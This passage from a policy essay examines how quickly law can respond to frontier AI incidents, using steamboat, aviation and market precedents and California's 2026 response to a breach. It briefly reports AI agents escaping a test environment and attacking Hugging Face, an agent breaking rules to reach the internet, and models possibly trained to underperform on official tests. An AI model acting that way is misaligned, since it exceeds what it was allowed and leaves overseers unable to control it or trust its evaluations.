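| Emergency rule | An agency with statutory power and a good reason for haste | Days to weeks | Everyone it covers, often for a limited time | 3 | By suing on the ground that there was no emergency or no power |
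| Guidance | An agency | Days to months | Nobody outside the agency | 6 | Usually by contesting a later penalty that relies on it |
| Licence condition | An agency that issues licences | Days to a year | The licence holder | 4 | At a hearing before the agency, then in court |
| Delegated rule | An agency with statutory power | Months to years | Everyone it covers | 2 | By suing over power, procedure or reasons |
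| Statute | A legislature, usually with the executive's signature | Months to years | Everyone it covers, agencies included | 1 | On constitutional grounds or, for a state law, because it conflicts with federal law |

Guidance and executive orders are quick because they mostly direct the government's own staff. A governor can tell an agency to write a report by a certain date, but generally needs a statute to impose a new duty on a private company. Emergency rules and licence conditions are quick and binding, but agencies can use them only if a legislature has already granted the power.

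A regulator can change a licence condition much faster than a general rule. A year after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes to American reactor licences that required operators to be able to keep reactors cool through a long loss of power. It put most of those requirements into a general rule only in 2019. Frontier AI developers in the United States and the EU do not need a licence to train or release a model, so regulators there have no licence to amend.

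### Steamboat boilers, 1838 and 1852

American steamboat boilers had been exploding for more than twenty years before Congress regulated them. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) describes how, in the 1830s, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why. The institute's committee ran experiments, published its findings and attached a draft bill, but Congress passed no law until after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838, killing more than a hundred people. President Van Buren signed a law 73 days later.

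That law omitted most of what the investigators had learned. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them a fee for each inspection. Congress did not specify how an inspector should test a boiler or what pressure was safe. Owners had to hire "skilled" engineers, but nobody licensed engineers or defined "skilled". Congress relied on punishment instead. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence, and causing a death through negligence was manslaughter. The explosions continued, and in 1848 the Commissioner of Patents counted about 230 since 1816, which had killed more than 2,500 people.

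The law of 30 August 1852 created an inspection service with nine supervising inspectors, whom the president appointed for their knowledge of steam engines. Congress capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, and local inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The local inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke those licences. The supervising inspectors met once a year and could write rules, such as how steamboats should pass one another. In *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008), the legal historian Jerry Mashaw treats the service as an early example of a modern regulatory agency, because the same officials made rules, issued licences and judged breaches.

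After the Steamboat Act of 1852, deaths from explosions fell sharply on the passenger boats it covered. The act did not cover freight boats or ferries, and it did not prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a hastily patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Congress rewrote the law in 1871.

Legal lag ends only when people obey a rule that meets the need. By that measure, the lag after the *Moselle* lasted more than 14 years, although the 1838 law looks like one of the quickest responses in American history if judged by its signing date.

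### Airworthiness directives

The FAA, the aviation regulator, can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft that probably exists in others of the same design. The directive is a binding rule, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying with it. The FAA usually invites comments first. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to owners and operators, who are bound as soon as they receive it, and publishes it afterwards.

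On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737. The NTSB later investigated the plane's missing bolts. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding about 171 aircraft until mechanics had inspected them, and airlines found loose bolts on other planes. On 24 January the FAA approved an inspection procedure, and the aircraft began flying again within days. The FAA could ground the aircraft before it knew why the panel had come off, because a grounded aircraft is safe whatever the cause.

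How well an earlier directive on a related model worked depended on the diagnosis behind it. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. It told pilots how to respond if the aircraft's controls pushed the nose down by mistake, but it did not name the software responsible, MCAS, and left it in place. That December the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

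### The trading pauses of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Computers had placed most of the orders, and nobody could immediately explain what happened.

The stock exchanges write rules for their own markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve them. The exchanges proposed a new rule within two weeks of the crash, and the SEC approved it on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 index moved by 10 percent within five minutes, trading in that share would stop for five minutes. The rule was a trial due to end in December. The SEC and the regulator of futures markets did not publish their joint report on the causes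 of the crash until 30 September, 16 weeks after the SEC approved the rule.

Less than a week into the trial, an erroneous trade in Washington Post shares triggered the first pause, although nothing was wrong with the market. The regulators continued the trial and extended it to more shares. In April 2013 they began replacing it with a system that blocks trades too far from the recent average price and pauses trading only if the price stays at the limit. On 24 August 2015 the new system produced nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds where trading stopped, resumed and stopped again. The exchanges changed how trading resumes after a halt, and the SEC made the system permanent in April 2019, almost nine years after the crash.

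The grounding of 2024 and the trading pauses were temporary measures that stopped the dangerous activity, were easy to reverse, and did not depend on knowing the cause. The steamboat inspections of 1852 and the eventual repair of the MAX did depend on knowing the cause, and they took much longer. An AI regulator could make the same distinction. After the Hugging Face breach, a temporary rule might have barred developers from running hacking tests on any system with a route to the internet until someone outside the company had checked the isolation. A rule about the models' readiness to cause harm would have had to wait until investigators understood the cause, as Anthropic's mistaken first diagnosis of its own incidents showed.

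Holding measures still have drawbacks. Airlines lost money on every grounded plane, and a pause in security testing could leave a developer knowing less about what its models can do. An agency must also already have the power to impose such measures, and in July 2026 no California agency did.

### California's clock

California's response to the breach began with a bill that the governor had vetoed two years earlier.

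| Date | What happened | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | No |
| June 2025 | The governor's expert group publishes its report | No |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 |
| 11–21 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents are inside Hugging Face's systems; OpenAI announces its part | – |
| 21 August 2026 | OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53 | No |
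| Early September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Agencies must first set up the schemes, in 2027 |
| 18 September 2026 | Executive Order N-9-26 | No, it binds state agencies |
| 23 September 2026 | Newsom names four expert advisers | No |
| 18 November 2026 | State agencies publish their recommendations | No |
| 7 December 2026 | Legislators introduce bills | No |

SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice instead.

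Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rebuilt SB 53 around that advice, as he announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires disclosure where SB 1047 would have required safeguards, and it drops the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and release a transparency report before each new frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

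The breach followed, and the state concluded that developers did not have to report it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major AI company to ask for a stronger version. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. But an AI company that asks to be regulated may still be asking for a rule based on the last incident. OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but probably not what happened in late May, when an OpenAI agent broke the company's own rules by reaching the internet.

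The governor's order came 59 days after OpenAI's announcement. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to make recommendations on four changes:

- placing independent verification organisations, certified outside bodies that check models and safety practices, inside large developers' laboratories;
- having such organisations verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
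- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an outside body would check regularly;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control.

Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that some of these measures had been in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The order also set deadlines for work on two laws Newsom had just signed. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying verification organisations, and the agency must publish its criteria by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, with work due by 1 December 2027. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a citizen could not have sued if the agency had missed its November deadline.

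The agency worked with four outside advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and published its report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards instead of letting companies choose their own. Outside bodies would test models during training, development and deployment, companies would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

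The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a page by campaigners who want an immediate cap, quotes the agency's report as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The agency's preference for a standby power makes sense if officials can use it quickly once the evidence arrives, which the campaigners doubt.

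On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. He also said he planned another executive order to let agencies prepare for the laws before they passed (Wolffe, 2026, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws — Before They Pass*). Agencies can usefully hire staff and draft forms before a bill passes, but they cannot enforce it, and the legislature may still change it.

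Bills followed on 7 December, the day the new legislature was sworn in. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. One bill, from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to self-improvement. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill seems to go further than the standby power in the November report.

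Five months after the breach, California's binding rules on reporting had not changed. SB 53 applied as before, and everything the state had produced in response was advice, an instruction to its own agencies, or a bill.

How long the rest takes depends on procedure as much as on politics. A California statute passed in a regular session normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so a bill signed in mid-2027 would bind developers from January 2028, nearly 18 months after the breach. At one generation of models every six months, that is a ratio of about 3. Newsom would prefer a special session. Under the state constitution, laws passed in a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends, unless two-thirds of each house vote to make them urgent. Wolffe reports that the laws would take effect immediately, but that would require the two-thirds vote. An urgency statute signed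 by the end of March 2027 would cut the lag to less than nine months and the ratio to about 1.4. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has called the report "a starting point that I will build on", and would probably be the one to call the session.

Even the slow path would be quicker than the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. Like Congress in 1938, California had the advantage that legislators had already argued over most of the bill's contents, and a vetoed bill can serve as a draft for the next one.

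### The federal bills and the EU's guidelines

Congress could go further than California or undo its work. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal duty to report the most serious events, and a separate Senate draft was more ambitious. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of talks between majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

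The same draft would override state AI laws, which could shorten or lengthen the lag depending on whether the override takes effect before the federal rules do. If Congress displaced SB 53 on the day the act passed but gave the federal agency two years to write its rules, frontier developers could spend those two years under no binding reporting duty. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect.

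Negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Neither measure had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

In principle, the European Commission can move faster, because it has already published guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and can revise them without a vote in Parliament. Bastians and Herbosch want it to confirm that "serious cybersecurity breaches" include attacks by a model, and to settle whether near misses count. Companies have a strong reason to follow the Commission's reading because only the Commission enforces these duties, but courts don't have to follow it. The Commission can also change some parts of the Act through binding delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council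 can block, but changing the definition of a serious incident takes a new law. The EU's quickest route to a wider reporting duty is therefore to revise the guidelines, which a company could contest if the Commission tried to fine it.

### What slows American agencies down

Most binding rules from American federal agencies must go through a procedure called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes its proposal, invites public comments, considers them, and publishes the final rule with reasons, generally at least 30 days before it takes effect. Companies can then ask a court to strike down the rule, arguing that the agency exceeded its power, skipped a step or failed to explain its decision.

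An agency may skip public comment if it has "good cause", as the FAA does for emergency directives. Courts read the exception narrowly, and some statutes add their own conditions. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, may issue an emergency standard only when workers face a grave danger. In November 2021 it used this power to require large employers to have workers vaccinated against Covid or tested weekly. The Supreme Court blocked the standard 69 days later, holding that Congress had given OSHA authority over workplace hazards, not public health in general.

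In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made it harder for agencies to defend rules based on unclear statutes. Herring fishermen had objected to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, because the statute let the government require observers but did not settle who should pay. For forty years, under a 1984 decision called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

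Suppose Congress passed an act requiring developers to report "serious AI incidents" without defining them, and the responsible agency decided that attacks during testing count. Before 2024 a court would probably have upheld that reading if it was reasonable. Now a judge would ask whether it is the best reading, and courts might disagree for years. The agency's decision would be much safer from challenge if Congress had written that the agency "may by rule define additional categories of incident". The Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can delegate such decisions, and a judge would then ask only whether the agency had stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

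The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* lets a company challenge a federal rule up to six years after the rule first harms it, even if the rule is much older. A frontier developer founded in 2030 could therefore challenge a 2027 rule in 2036, even if every existing competitor had accepted it.

These decisions interpret federal law, but California's courts review state agencies under their own doctrine and give considerable weight to rules made under power the legislature has delegated. This makes California a better place than Washington, D.C., to try a fast rulemaking power, provided Congress does not override the state's AI laws.

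### Letting an agency add reportable categories

The Institute for Law & AI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of critical safety incident by regulation, without waiting for a bill. It argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways models will go wrong, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

California's ordinary rulemaking includes a comment period of at least 45 days and a legal review by a separate state office, so even a simple change takes at least several months. Emergency regulations are much quicker because an agency normally gives only five working days' notice and the reviewing office has ten days to approve or reject the regulation. An approved regulation lasts 180 days unless the agency renews it. If the Office of Emergency Services had held the power to issue emergency regulations in July 2026 and spent two weeks drafting, developers could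 have had a wider duty to report by late August. The agency would have had to show that an emergency existed. Ordinary rulemaking, with a full hearing, could have followed while the temporary rule was in force.

Federal drug law offers a precedent with a longer record. In the 1980s chemists avoided drug laws by slightly altering banned molecules, and Congress took too long to ban each new version. In 1984 it let the Attorney General control a new drug temporarily, after 30 days' notice, when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), partly because Congress had set out what the Attorney General must consider. Chemists kept making new variants, and by 2018 so many variants of fentanyl were appearing that the Drug Enforcement Administration controlled the whole family of related substances at once.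 Officials who can add items to a list quickly may still fall behind if each item is written too narrowly around the last case.

Opponents of the power can fairly say the legislature has already considered something like it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The version Newsom signed instead has the state's technology department send the legislature yearly recommendations on the definitions. Legislators evidently wanted to keep those decisions, because a definition determines who must bear the cost of the law.

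The objection is weaker for incident categories. A company that becomes a "large developer" takes on every duty in the act, while a company that must report one more kind of event only has to write a short notice. A mistake does little harm, and officials can correct it. The stronger worry is that an office with few specialists will add categories after every headline and receive more reports than it can handle, or that a governor will use the power against a company out of favour. Legislators could limit both dangers by allowing only categories of observable events connected to catastrophic risk, requiring published reasons, and giving the agency no control over penalties. The quarterly computing limits in the Bonta and Becker bill would need stricter safeguards, since a change of a few percentage points could cost a developer far more than any report.

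### Drafting rules with AI

Governments have also begun to use AI to write rules. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councillor who proposed it revealed this after it became law. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to draft and review legislation with AI, which it expected to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, aiming to finish a draft within 30 days.

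The case for using AI to draft rules is strongest when a shortage of skilled drafters causes the lag. A state emergency office that has never written a rule on AI could have a model compare incident definitions in other jurisdictions, find conflicts with existing law and draft several versions for officials to debate. AI can also help agencies with the comments they must read. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and it identified nearly the same themes as officials did.

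Drafting rarely takes most of the time, however. The GAO attributed OSHA's seven-year average to procedure, shifting priorities and the standard of judicial review, and faster drafting would change none of these. Companies and campaigners can also use the same models to write comments, and an agency that has to answer a hundred thousand detailed objections may save no time overall.

Accuracy was the first objection to AI-written rules. When the administration's cost-cutting team ran an AI tool over housing regulations in 2025, staff told *The Washington Post* that it had misread the law in several places. Models have improved a great deal since then, and responsibility is now the harder problem. American courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it made the rule. If an official chose the result first and a model then wrote the reasons, the agency's explanation would only defend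 a decision already made, and the people who commented on the rule would not have reached anyone who could change it. In December, KCLU's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported an attempt to keep AI out of drafting the state's laws altogether.

A ban on AI in rule drafting would also stop harmless uses, such as checking cross-references. But rules on frontier AI call for particular care, because the best drafting models come from the companies those rules would govern. An official who asks a developer's model to define a reportable incident could not easily detect a definition that slightly favours the developer, whether through the model's training or by accident. The agency could reduce this risk by using models from competing developers, publishing its prompts, and having a named official defend each choice.

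A safer use of the models is to look for gaps in a draft that people have written. Officials could have several models invent hundreds of plausible incidents and apply the proposed definition to each, then read the cases it fails to cover. A legislator who had tried this on SB 53 in 2025 might well have found a case in which an agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company without injuring anyone.

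## Writing rules that adjust to new capabilities

Lawmakers can avoid some of the delay in updating a rule by writing future adjustments into it. Under American merger law, for example, companies must notify the government of a planned merger above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission adjusts this threshold every year in line with the size of the economy, and by 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without another vote in Congress.

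A rule that adjusts to new capabilities needs a fact that triggers the change, someone with authority to decide whether that fact has occurred, and a consequence that legislators fixed in advance. Merger law has an easy trigger because the government already measures the economy. Nobody publishes an equally trusted measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so lawmakers have to use indirect measures.

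| Device | What triggers a change | Who decides | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Training passes a set number of operations | The developer counts; a regulator may check | Efficient models stay below the line |
| Developer threshold | Spending or revenue passes a set sum | The company's accounts settle it | Small developers can build capable models |
| Capability threshold | Test results reach a set level | Whoever runs the tests | Developers avoid testing or score low on purpose |
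| Sunset clause | A date arrives | The legislature | Renewal without review, or an accidental lapse |
| Sandbox | A supervised trial produces results | The regulator | The trial says little about firms outside it |
| Advance change plan | The developer makes a change the plan describes | The regulator beforehand, then the developer | The plan covers only changes somebody foresaw |

### Computing-power thresholds

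Training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, is the most common trigger in AI law. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders who run or monitor data centres may be able to verify it. But the report advises against using it alone, partly because it does not reflect how widely people use a model.

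California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which companies it covers. A company that has never started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier developer, whatever its models can do. The EU AI Act instead bases its strictest duties on whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold as subject to the same duties.

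Some capable models already fall below these lines. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better when they use more computing to answer, and that computing does not count as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty based on computing used to answer. Developers can also stay below a line by fine-tuning or enlarging an existing model, or by reusing its parts. SB 53 limits this by counting the computing a developer uses to modify an earlier model.

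### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a developer trained a model with exactly 10²⁶ operations in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Better algorithms and data then let others reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years:

Operations needed = 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for *g*, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60, using weights that its author chose by judgement.

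| Yearly factor | Needed in January 2027 | Needed in January 2028 | Months until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 40 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that in January 2028 a developer could match the 2026 model with one percent of the computing power at which SB 53 starts to apply. Two years is a short time for a legislature, since even a California bill signed in mid-2027 would normally not take effect until 1 January 2028.

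The true rate could be lower for small developers than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and both help more as a developer uses more computing power. Epoch AI notes that published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 a year. That range is far too wide for a formula like the one in merger law.

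Anyone updating the threshold must also decide what it is for, which no measurement can settle. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should have risen 125-fold in three years, because the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If it is meant to cover every model as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023, it should have fallen a thousandfold over the same period at Epoch AI's rate.

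### The EU's power to move the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. This is much quicker than passing a new law, but the Commission must first decide that a change is necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

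Legislators could have set a deadline, as they did for a different power in their 2026 amendments. Those amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, require delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety law.

Moving the threshold also makes it harder for developers to predict their duties. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, counted about 25 models above 10²⁵ operations and 63 at 10²⁴. If the Commission lowered the threshold tenfold, dozens of developers could face duties they had not expected when they started training. Carey argues that an adjustable threshold is always based on past models and so gives companies little certainty about future ones. Applying each new threshold only to models whose training starts after a published date would partly answer this objection, but it would leave out existing models.

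### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a list of the biggest spenders to change more slowly than training methods, and generalist legislators can follow it more easily. The high threshold also exempts start-ups.

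Rules that apply to a whole company cover dangers that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a spy stealing a training method. They also avoid disputes about when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability, whatever it calls the model.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already treats firms under common control as one in banking and labour cases, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They admit they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to developers far behind the frontier. California's experts judged company-wide thresholds generally undesirable.

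SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers that pass a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded company with no customers could pass the computing threshold and still escape those duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product. A statute that applied these duties to companies meeting either threshold, or that counted spending instead of revenue, would leave fewer gaps but cover more firms.

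### Triggers based on measured capability

A model's capabilities are closer to what legislators worry about than its size or its owner's wealth. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that already require stronger security and controls when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. But these companies wrote the thresholds themselves and can change them.

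In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed an updatable rule for EU officials. According to the summary in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, they combine a model's scores on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one number. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, sets the weight of each score by finding the combination that best separates existing models. The authority picks a reference model, whose score becomes the threshold, and can update the rule by picking another.

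However, once most models score near the maximum on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the results of 179 models to put 38 tests on one scale, so that researchers can add harder tests without starting a new scale. But a single overall score doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at. The paper found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a software-engineering test and lower than predicted on one that uses images. A model with a modest overall score could therefore be unusually good at breaking into computers, so legislators would need separate tests for the abilities they fear most.

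Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would avoid investigating dangerous properties if finding them brought new duties, as it would under a capability trigger. Merrow, the imaginary developer that concealed a tester's finding about water plants, would have had one more reason to stay quiet. Developers could also avoid the duties by training a model to do badly on the official test.

Combining the triggers reduces this problem. The law could use a low computing threshold as a filter and presume that any model above it is dangerous until an outside tester finds otherwise. A developer would then gain nothing by refusing the test. California's experts recommended using compute as no more than a first filter, and the Joint Research Centre (2025) recommended reserving the most expensive safety tests for models above a capability threshold or meant for high-risk uses. The computing threshold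 would still need to fall as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules could eventually stop working, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

In the JOLT Digest, Skladany proposes laws that would be triggered automatically by AI's effects on society. This could suit gradual effects such as unemployment, but a law triggered by a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

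### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which is meant to make the law's supporters argue for it again. Whether they do depends on who prepares the review. In Texas, state agencies expire at regular intervals, usually 12 years, and a standing commission of legislators with its own staff reviews each one first. Texas has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since 1977. Colorado passed the first law of this kind in 1976, and some three dozen states followed within a few years. Several later dropped theirs because the reviews took more time than legislators had.

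Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed another, which let the government demand business records, several times before newspapers revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The power's next expiry, in June 2015, gave Congress an occasion to end that programme, and it did. Congress had not used the earlier expiry dates to do so, before a leak made the programme public.

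Expiry can also remove a law that few people oppose. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about attacks without breaching antitrust law. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan to extend it through fiscal 2035, after political objections delayed a long-term renewal.

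The same draft bill, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, contains a sunset clause for AI. It would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and would put federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would turn existing state protections into a federal ceiling.

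The clause would end the block on state laws after three years unless Congress renewed it. Companies that prefer a single national rule would have to persuade Congress to do so, which gives them a reason to make the federal rules work. But if a new generation of models comes out every six months, the block would last for six generations. If the draft had been law in July 2026, California legislators probably could not have written the frontier bills they introduced that December.

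### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed, while the regulator learns what rules the product needs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started the best-known one in 2016, for financial technology. Economists found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it than firms that had not yet entered, and were about 50 percent more likely to raise any.

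Those results measure what firms gained, not whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules. Some of the extra money may have come from investors who took admission as official approval. Utah offers a small example of better rulemaking. In 2024 it created an office that can relax rules for AI companies and study the results. The office studied mental health first, and in 2025 the state passed a law on mental-health chatbots.

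The AI Act requires each EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids regulatory fines but remains liable for damage. Sandboxes suit a hospital tool used on a limited number of patients better than a frontier model. A supervised trial protects outsiders only if the system stays inside the test environment, and OpenAI's agents left theirs in July. US regulators also have little to offer frontier developers in exchange for supervision, because there are few binding rules to relax.

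### Change plans that regulators approve in advance

The FDA also regulates medical devices, and it normally reviews a device again when its maker changes it significantly. Repeated review is awkward for AI software, which makers may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the agency may approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends, the data and tests it will use for each, the results a change must achieve, and the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change still needs FDA review.

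The agency had already tried the idea in February 2020, when it authorised the first AI software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart, along with the maker's plan for modifying it.

A frontier developer could submit a similar plan for changes such as longer periods of unsupervised work or access to new tools, with a safety test that the model must pass before each step. The public would know the conditions beforehand, and the developer could proceed as soon as it met them. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but no official has to approve them.

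The method has two weaknesses for frontier AI. First, an FDA plan must keep the device within its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Second, some abilities appear only after training, so a plan should require the developer to stop and return to the regulator when a test finds something the plan does not mention.

### How the rules on recombinant DNA were loosened

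In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

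About 150 people, mostly biologists, met for four days in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Many resisted any limits. On the last evening, lawyers explained that a laboratory could be liable if its workers fell ill, and the next day nearly everyone accepted a set of precautions. Researchers would match the safeguards to the estimated danger, using sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They would not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

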